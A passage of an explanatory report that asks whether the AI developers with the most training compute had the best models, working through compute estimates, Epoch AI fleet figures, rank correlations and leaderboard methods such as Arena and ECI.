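# Did the AI developers with the most training compute have the best models?

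## What is being compared and why compute was expected to decide it

Companies train a large AI model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. People in the field call this computing power "compute", and since at least 2017 many of them have expected the developer with the most of it to have the best model. Five developers matter most for testing that expectation against the record from 2023 to late 2026: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok), a company Elon Musk started in 2023.

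The test compares each developer's compute rank with its model rank. The compute rank is its position when developers are sorted by compute, and the model rank is its position when they are sorted by the score of their best released model on a named leaderboard at a named date. Both ranks are harder to establish than they sound, partly because "compute" can mean the amount used in one training run or all the compute a developer has.

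### How training compute is counted

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For language models a short rule gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads in training. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI training, gives the same figure, with exceptions for networks that use one parameter in several places. The training program then works backwards through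 the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to about six.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, a roughly ten-thousandfold increase. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The Llama figure is reliable because Meta published both inputs. Most leading developers publish neither, so outsiders have to infer them.

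The rule covers pretraining, the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers tune the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. Extensive reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, produces a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

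Post-training used to add little to total training compute, but the forum essay *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* considers what would follow if reinforcement learning came to need as much chip time as pretraining. According to a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. A ranking of recent models by 6ND therefore covers only pretraining and may miss a good part of the total.

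### What scaling laws say and leave out

Much of the faith in compute rests on scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's size and training data to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. For its Chinchilla study of 2022, a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and arrived at:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

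with E ≈ 1.69, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become. A and B are constants, and their two terms shrink as parameters and tokens increase. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when N and D grow at about the same rate. A developer with ten times the compute should thus use about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens, which cuts the A term by about 32% and the B term by about 28%. Another tenfold increase cuts what is left by the same percentages. So loss falls predictably with compute, but each step costs ten times as much as the one before.

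The DeepMind team trained these models with essentially one recipe, so the curve predicts what a developer would gain from a larger run of its own. It doesn't account for differences in data or algorithms between developers, which can matter a great deal. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, although both took the same amount of compute to train.

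Researchers use "compute efficiency" to describe how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Multiplying training compute by compute efficiency gives "effective compute". Suppose one developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and a rival uses only 10^26 but has a recipe four times as efficient. Relative to the first developer's recipe, the rival's effective compute is 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so scaling laws would predict that the rival's model should be better.

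Gaps of that size do occur between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study, estimated that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and that Microsoft uses it 60.5 times as efficiently. Microsoft's figure is probably high partly because of its Phi series, small models trained partly on text written by larger models. The estimate doesn't count the compute used for those larger models. The study also found that models at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as models at the 5th. A compute gap that wide outweighs most differences in recipe. The leading developers are much closer to each other in compute, so a factor of two or three in efficiency could change their order.

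### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that compute decides AI progress may mean any of these:

- A given developer's models get better when it uses more compute.
- The developer with the largest fleet has the best model.
- The model with the largest training run is the best model.

Scaling laws support the claim about a given developer, as does the statement in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that "Bigger training runs yield better models." Only the claims about the largest fleet and the largest run rank developers against each other, and they need separate evidence.

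Fleet size and training compute also need separate tests, because a developer can easily have the largest fleet without having trained the largest model. A compute fleet is all the AI chips that a developer can use at a given date, whether it owns or rents them. The final training run takes up only part of the fleet, and the rest serves users, runs experiments or does other work. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expected Google and Meta to use only around 30% of their AI chips for developing advanced AI, with most of the remainder going to recommendation algorithms. Renting makes fleets harder to count, since OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft and Anthropic rents them from Amazon.

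### Who expected compute to decide the race

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came to see compute as more important between 2016 and 2017. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, he wrote in February 2016 that large clusters of chips were worth having but mattered less than ideas from top people. By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. A month later he wrote that Google Brain, a Google research group, had impressive results because it had ten to a hundred times as many GPUs (the chips most used for AI) as anyone else. He estimated Brain's total at around 100,000; OpenAI had 600. His list of things OpenAI needed to do included "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage."

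His reasoning partly answers the objection about recipes. He argued that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, so hardware limited what researchers could discover, and that with enough of it they would find the right algorithms. On this view, developers can use a large fleet to run the experiments that lead to a better recipe, and so improve their compute efficiency.

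Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, made a different argument to Musk in January 2018. In an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he suggested that compute would be "necessary (and possibly even sufficient)" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He argued that anyone could re-implement a published algorithm almost immediately, so a company with Google's scale would absorb whatever a smaller laboratory discovered. Earlier that day, Musk had told OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". That December, he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at 0% without a dramatic change in "execution and resources". OpenAI went on to raise billions, so its later successes don't simply refute him.

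Similar forecasts followed once chatbots had become a business. In August 2023, Patel and Nishball's *Google Gemini Eats The World* predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's pretraining compute fivefold by the end of the year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* presented a more formal version that November. In its model, better methods allow more developers to afford a given level of performance, and also allow every developer to get more out of its existing budget. The largest investor in compute therefore reaches each new capability first, and the others reach it as methods improve further.

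That conclusion depends on the better methods reaching everyone. If they multiply every developer's effective compute by the same factor, the developers' order stays the same, but it can change if one of them keeps a good method to itself. Karpathy could assume that methods would appear in papers, whereas the leading developers now keep many of theirs secret. That secrecy may not last long, though. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* discusses o1, whose central idea competitors soon had as well, and suggests that a year's lead "might be too much to actually secure".

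A shared idea may also help the largest developer most. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other innovations behave like this, the largest training runs benefit most from them. However, the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, and the largest training runs of 2025 used more than a hundred million times as much compute.

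Some well-known statements about compute claim less than they first appear to. Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that each new model requires a giant new cluster, but that doesn't establish which of the developers with such clusters will have the best model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expected dominance in compute to keep offering "significant benefits to AI leadership", which is a weaker claim than that compute decides who leads. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI told investors in an April 2026 memo that its early build-out gave it a key advantage over its rival. The memo's subject line was "Compute is the ballgame", according to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over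 Anthropic to Investors*, but its argument was largely about having the capacity to serve customers.

Having good models may also lead a company to acquire more compute. Dean projected that AI chips would become concentrated among the leading AI companies, with growing revenue from their models driving the build-out. The companies with the most chips would then tend to have the best models, even if the good models came first.

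### Measuring how well two orders agree

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), expresses the agreement between two orders as a number from −1 to 1. For n developers without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a developer's two ranks and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0.

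In early 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked the five developers on several criteria and predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of the year, despite ranking it last on compute. The ranks are one forecaster's judgement.

| Developer | Compute rank | Model rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
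| OpenAI | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 26) / (5 × 24) = −0.3. On these ranks, more compute goes with slightly worse models. But FutureSearch also called Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "effectively tied" on model quality. Swapping Anthropic and Google changes ρ to 0.1. Across the six possible orderings of those three developers, ρ ranges from −0.6 to 0.2.

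Even if their ranks were certain, five developers are too few to settle much. They can be ordered in only 120 ways, so if compute had nothing to do with quality, the two rankings would still match perfectly 1 time in 120, and ρ would be 0.8 or more about 7% of the time. By the usual standard, a result is significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. With five developers, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal meets that standard, so a real but moderate advantage from compute would nearly always go undetected.

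Repeating the comparison at ten dates doesn't give fifty independent observations, because a developer with a large fleet of chips in spring usually still has one in autumn. Adding dozens of small developers would make the result more statistically certain, but mostly because companies with a thousand times the compute build better models, which is little evidence of how the top developers rank against each other.

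The choice of date can change the answer too. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, from mid-2026, said that Google's Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best model in the world in November 2025, but that Google had since fallen far behind OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google had the most compute throughout, its case fits the expectation in November 2025 but not eight months later.

Developers release models many months after they start building the sites to train them. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* estimated that a one-gigawatt site takes nine months or more to build, plus two or three to install the hardware. The model must then be trained and tested. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Fleets grow a lot in the meantime, and Dean projected growth of 3.4 times a year for the leading company. Comparing today's models with today's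 fleets therefore counts chips that played no part in the training, and makes a company that has just finished a large build-out look as if it had wasted it. A fairer test would use the fleet each developer had while it was training the model, but developers seldom publish their training dates.

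## How much computing power each developer had

AI developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they use, so their compute rankings are based on estimates. The most detailed estimates are in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users*, a dataset first published in September 2026 that covers all five developers. Epoch AI converts whatever is public about each developer, such as its electrical power, spending or chip purchases, into H100-equivalents (H100e).

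One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, measured by the peak number of 8-bit operations per second in its specifications. Google's TPUv7, a chip it designs for itself, can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. A chip's speed in practice may differ from its specifications.

Most of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range of plausible values. It then draws a value from every range, calculates the fleet size, and repeats this many times. It reports the median result and a 90% interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the ranges are guesses.

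### From gigawatts and cloud bills to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its power capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out how to get from 1.9 GW to a number of chips:

1. Adjust the power figure. OpenAI rounded it, may have miscounted, and may have included power for cooling and other building equipment. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the figure covers computing equipment only. After these adjustments the median is 1,950 megawatts.
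2. Work out which chips used the power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year match what Nvidia was selling shortly before.
3. Convert power to chips. With its share of the surrounding computing equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore runs about 690 H100e of the older chip or 1,210 H100e of the newer one.
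4. Add up the chips. The median is 1.74 million H100e, or about 890 per megawatt.

The newer chips explain why OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years while its electrical power grew less than tenfold. If the 1.9 GW did include cooling, the fleet might have been only a little over a million H100e.

OpenAI's cloud spending can be used to check the estimate based on power. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on rented computing in 2025, which suggests 1.64 million H100e at the prices of the time, close to the power-based estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power. Epoch AI uses the power-based estimate because it needs fewer assumptions.

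Anthropic hasn't published a comparable power figure. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. A company may well understate a rival's resources to investors, so Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. About half of the power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 980 for the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic also rents. The average for this mix is 865 H100e per megawatt, so 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e.

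Other evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Amazon built a campus for it in Indiana that held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Anthropic rents many more chips elsewhere, so a total above a million is plausible. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's. A fleet 42% the size of OpenAI's would have been about 730,000 H100e, which is below the low end of Epoch AI's interval. Trainium and Google chips cost less to rent, which may explain part of the gap. Anthropic may also have added much of its capacity late in the year, when new chips would have added little to the 2025 bill.

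For the end of 2024, the bill is the main evidence. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion in 2024, and the growth from there to $6.8 billion suggests that it was spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year when 2024 ended. An H100e cost about $1.95 an hour to rent, and a year has 8,760 hours:

$3.58 billion / ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

xAI is the easiest to count, because most of its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, and its owner has disclosed a good deal about them. (SpaceX acquired xAI, which now goes by the name SpaceXAI.) The two sites had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for other sites and rented chips. It also allows a one-in-three chance that part of a further group of 110,000 chips was already running. This makes the median 635,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 615,000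 instead, which is what 554,000 and 61,000 add up to without the further group. The table below uses 635,000, because Epoch AI shows the calculation behind it. xAI comes fifth with either number.

### Chips owned and chips used

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Google and Meta each own a huge fleet of chips, but their AI laboratories get only part of it. Epoch AI's separate *AI Chip Owners* dataset assigns each chip to the company that controls it, so a chip that Anthropic rents from Google counts as Google's. Google owned about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Meta about 2.3 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google had about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company.

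Ranking developers by the computing power they own would therefore put Google far ahead, with OpenAI and Anthropic at the bottom. Ownership doesn't explain well who has the best model, because a Google chip rented to Anthropic may well be training Claude. But the ownership ranking resembles FutureSearch's compute ranking from early 2026, which put Google first, xAI second and OpenAI fourth. If Epoch AI's ranking by use replaced FutureSearch's compute ranking, the rank correlation between compute and FutureSearch's model ranking would be 0.5 instead of −0.3.

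To estimate what DeepMind used, Epoch AI starts with the 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 3.73 million H100e of Google's own chips that Google had bought. Google probably hadn't yet installed the chips that suppliers had sold most recently. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that installation took about three months, though it later cut this to weeks. Epoch AI assumes a delay of 1.5 to six months, which leaves 3.42 million H100e in operation.

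DeepMind's share of those is largely a guess. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. The cloud business rents chips to other companies, but it also runs Gemini for business customers, which Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's use. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

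0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Multiplying 3.42 million by 46% gives about 1.57 million. The full calculation has a median of 1.58 million because medians of uncertain quantities don't multiply exactly. If DeepMind's share were 51%, it would have had as much compute as OpenAI. Epoch AI considers anything from about a third to two-thirds plausible, and nobody outside Google knows the actual share, so it's uncertain which developer had the most compute.

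Some evidence suggests that DeepMind gets a large share of Google's computing power. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent nearly $17 billion in 2025 on a budget line that consists mainly of shared AI research, almost as much as OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. Google also gets its chips more cheaply, because it designs many of them and doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of Google's compute, before counting any used to serve users. But Google also needs AI chips for advertising, search, maps, translation and self-driving cars. Epoch AI has even less evidence for 2024, and describes its estimate of the share for that year, 25% to 75%, as "a fairly unprincipled guess".

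Meta presents the same difficulty. It had about 1.72 million H100e of its own chips in operation at the end of 2025, but many of them ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI laboratory, had 52% of this compute (interval 33% to 81%), though it calls the estimate "vibe-sy". A small amount of rented compute brings the laboratory's estimated total to 996,000 H100e. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but this doesn't establish the total because Meta hasn't said whom it counts as a researcher.

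It is also unclear which chips to count for OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft uses some of its chips to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI leaves these out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI neither pays for them nor controls them. It includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, which does pay for them, and they made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Counting the Microsoft chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, to nearly 2.2 million H100e, which would give it a clearer lead.

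### How firm the order is

These are Epoch AI's medians in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) |
| Meta | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) |
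| xAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 635,000 (587,000–787,000) |

The intervals overlap a good deal, but it is possible to calculate roughly how likely each developer was to be ahead of another. Suppose that each estimate follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that the errors are independent. The probability that developer A had more compute than developer B is then

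P(A > B) = Φ( ln(m_A / m_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where m is the median, σ is the natural logarithm of the interval's upper end divided by its lower end, all divided by 3.29, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the end of 2025, σ is about 0.17 for OpenAI and 0.28 for DeepMind. The logarithm of the ratio of their medians is 0.096, so the formula gives Φ(0.29), or about 61.5%. Even that may be a little high. OpenAI's interval extends further below its median than above it, and centring both curves on the middle of their intervals reduces the probability to 54%.

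The same formula gives a 79% probability that DeepMind was ahead of Anthropic, 68% that Anthropic was ahead of Meta, and 92% that Meta was ahead of xAI. The probability that all five were in the order of their medians is a little over 20%.

Some of these comparisons are probably more certain than the formula implies, because the errors aren't independent. For example, if Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, its figures for Google and Meta are both too high, but the order of the two companies may not change. The formula gives a 92% chance that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic, whereas Epoch AI considers it almost certain, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money. It is fairly safe to say that xAI was last of the five at the end of 2025. OpenAI and DeepMind were about equally likely to be first.

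The order at the end of 2024 is less certain still. DeepMind's median was higher than OpenAI's, but the probability that DeepMind was ahead is about 58%, and OpenAI would have been first if Epoch AI had based its estimate on OpenAI's cloud bill instead of OpenAI's power capacity. Meta, Anthropic and xAI had medians between 203,000 and 248,000, so their ranks mean very little.

The fleets have changed a lot since then. Epoch AI has no formal estimate for the end of 2026, but spending gives some indication. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to its share-sale prospectus. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, including infrastructure, and found that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold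 a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's third-quarter spending comes to close to $40 billion a year, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Their fleets may therefore be much closer in size than they were a year earlier, though prices differ too much between contracts to be sure.

Part of Anthropic's growth came from renting capacity at xAI's data centers, which a count of owned chips would miss. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2. Forlini put the value of Anthropic's deals with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. By mid-2026 SpaceX's two sites had about 1.4 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimated that about 1.1 million of these remained for xAI.

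### What the fleets are used for

Developers divide their chips between experiments, final training runs and serving users (also called inference). This split matters for the claim that compute decides who has the best model, because a developer with a very popular product needs many chips to serve its users, and those chips do little to improve its next model.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. The estimate is based on press reports of documents shown to investors, which included projections for the last months of the year. The documents also spread the cost of research compute over several years, and Epoch AI assumed a period of two years to calculate the annual amount.

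Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. Those runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending. Serving users took 26%, and the remaining two-thirds went to experiments, producing artificial training data, unreleased models, and other research.

Final training runs were also a minority of research and development compute spending at two Chinese developers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI, using research spending that the two Chinese companies disclosed when they went public. Denain and Wu expected a developer that is catching up to need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Much of MiniMax's high figure also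 comes from a single video model whose cost is very uncertain. These percentages are shares of spending, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than in a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations performed.

By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between research and serving users, which left around 900,000 H100e for research at the end of the year. DeepMind may have had about a million, judging from Alphabet's spending, although Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence. So even if OpenAI had the largest total, DeepMind could easily have had more compute for developing models.

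Anthropic was also closer to OpenAI in research compute than in total compute. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, about 60% of its $6.8 billion cloud bill. If it used the same share of its chips for research at the end of the year, it had about 710,000 H100e for research, nearly 80% of OpenAI's amount, while its total fleet was 68% the size of OpenAI's. Both companies' research figures are rough because they apply the share of a year's spending to the chips in use on one day.

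### Estimating a single training run

Ranking models by training compute requires a separate estimate for each final run. Where a developer has published the number of parameters and tokens, the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token is enough. Otherwise the best alternative is usually to estimate how many chips the developer used and for how long:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

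Peak speed is measured in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because the chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts utilisation at around 30–50% for large training runs.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, shows how far apart the estimates can be. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, partly by studying satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the 16-bit precision that is common in training. With utilisation of 40%, the low end is

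40,000 × (90 × 86,400) × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

and the high end is about 5.6 × 10^26. These are fairly extreme values, because each combines a low number of chips with a short run or a high number with a long one. The true figure could still be outside the range, however, if OpenAI used chips at other sites. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster".

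Other estimates of the same run differ by a factor of more than sixty:

| Estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute | FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list of large models | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Epoch AI's cluster estimate | about 1.2–5.6 × 10^26 | Chips and days, at 40% utilisation |
| Epoch AI's cost estimate | about 1.4 × 10^26 | $200 million at $2 per H100-hour, at 40% utilisation |
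| *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | 4.0 × 10^27 | Third-party estimates of parameters and tokens |

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's list of models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The $200 million is Epoch AI's rough figure for pretraining in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which also suggests a total cost slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on Grok 4. That total would point to the upper half of the cluster range, so Epoch AI's later work doesn't support the figure in its list.

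The highest estimate, 4.0 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, is even harder to believe. A run of that size would have kept 100,000 H100s busy for more than three years at 40% utilisation, so the figure is almost certainly too high. It comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the statistical study from MIT, which takes the sizes of large closed models from the website LifeArchitect.ai and acknowledges that they are very uncertain. The study reaches similar conclusions when it leaves out the figures from that website.

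The choice of estimate also changes where GPT-4.5 ranks. xAI released Grok 3 at about the same time, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 used about a seventh as much compute as Grok 3 by the figure in Epoch AI's list, between about a quarter as much and slightly more by the cluster estimate, and nearly nine times as much by the MIT study's figure.

### When compute is inferred from test scores

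Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP by imputation. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known. It then used each curve to find the compute that would normally produce GPT-4.5's score, and took the median across benchmarks.

This is a reasonable way to judge whether a model is likely to have passed 10^25 FLOP, which is the list's purpose. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But the estimates can't be used to test whether more compute produces better models, because the method assumes that it does and gives models with high scores high compute estimates. Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude these estimates from any analysis of compute and benchmarks, and marks them in its database for this purpose.

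Imputation also hides the models that would count against the claim. DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model, took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train. When Epoch AI left it out of the data and imputed its compute from its scores, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model had scored unusually well for its compute, but imputation made it look like a typical model trained with much more. GPT-4.5 probably shows the opposite error. If it took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train but its scores were typical of a much smaller run, imputation would underestimate its compute and hide that OpenAI had got less than expected for the compute it used.

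This affects many of the best-known models of 2024. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from benchmark scores, although Anthropic's comments about training costs give some independent support for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet figure. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 2 and Grok 3 rest on published details or on evidence about hardware. A fair comparison of training compute with benchmark scores has to rely mainly on models like these last three, so it can reveal much more about Meta and xAI than about Google and Anthropic.

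Estimates that don't use benchmark scores can be far off as well. In Epoch AI's database, a compute figure labeled "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and one labeled "likely" by a factor of ten. Leading models of the same period often differ in training compute by less than that.

Most closed models released since early 2025 have no usable estimate. Imputation doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they get part of their performance from extra computation while they answer. Epoch AI says only that each probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is speculative. It starts from the estimate for an earlier Claude model and assumes that Anthropic used more compute for Opus 4.

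Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argued that the developers already know how much compute each of their models took and could publish the numbers immediately. Until they do, outsiders can roughly compare how much computing power the developers had in late 2025, but can't say which of the leading models of 2026 had the largest training run.

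## How models are ranked and how firm the ranks are

Several organisations publish leaderboards of AI models, so a developer's model rank is easier to look up than its compute rank. Three of the best known are Arena, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. They measure different things, and the top scores are often so close that their order could be due to chance.

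### Arena: votes between two answers

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, has ranked models by users' votes since 2023. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore gives each model a rating R and fits all the ratings to all the votes at once, using a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

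P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one rated 10 points above should win about 51%.

Voters tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Arena, introduced a correction called style control, which adds terms for length, headers, bold text and lists to the formula. If longer answers win more often regardless of which model wrote them, the fit attributes that advantage to length instead of to the model. Arena found that length had by far the largest effect. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Style control can overcorrect, since some long answers win because they contain more useful information.

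Arena's main leaderboard rewards answers that people like when they read them. That is a reasonable test of a chatbot, but many voters can't easily check a difficult proof or a long program.

### ECI: many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and few models have taken all of them, so a plain average would favour models that had taken the easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind ECI, solves this with a method similar to one that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

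score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 should score about 25% and a model at 150 about 72%.

Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the published scores. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

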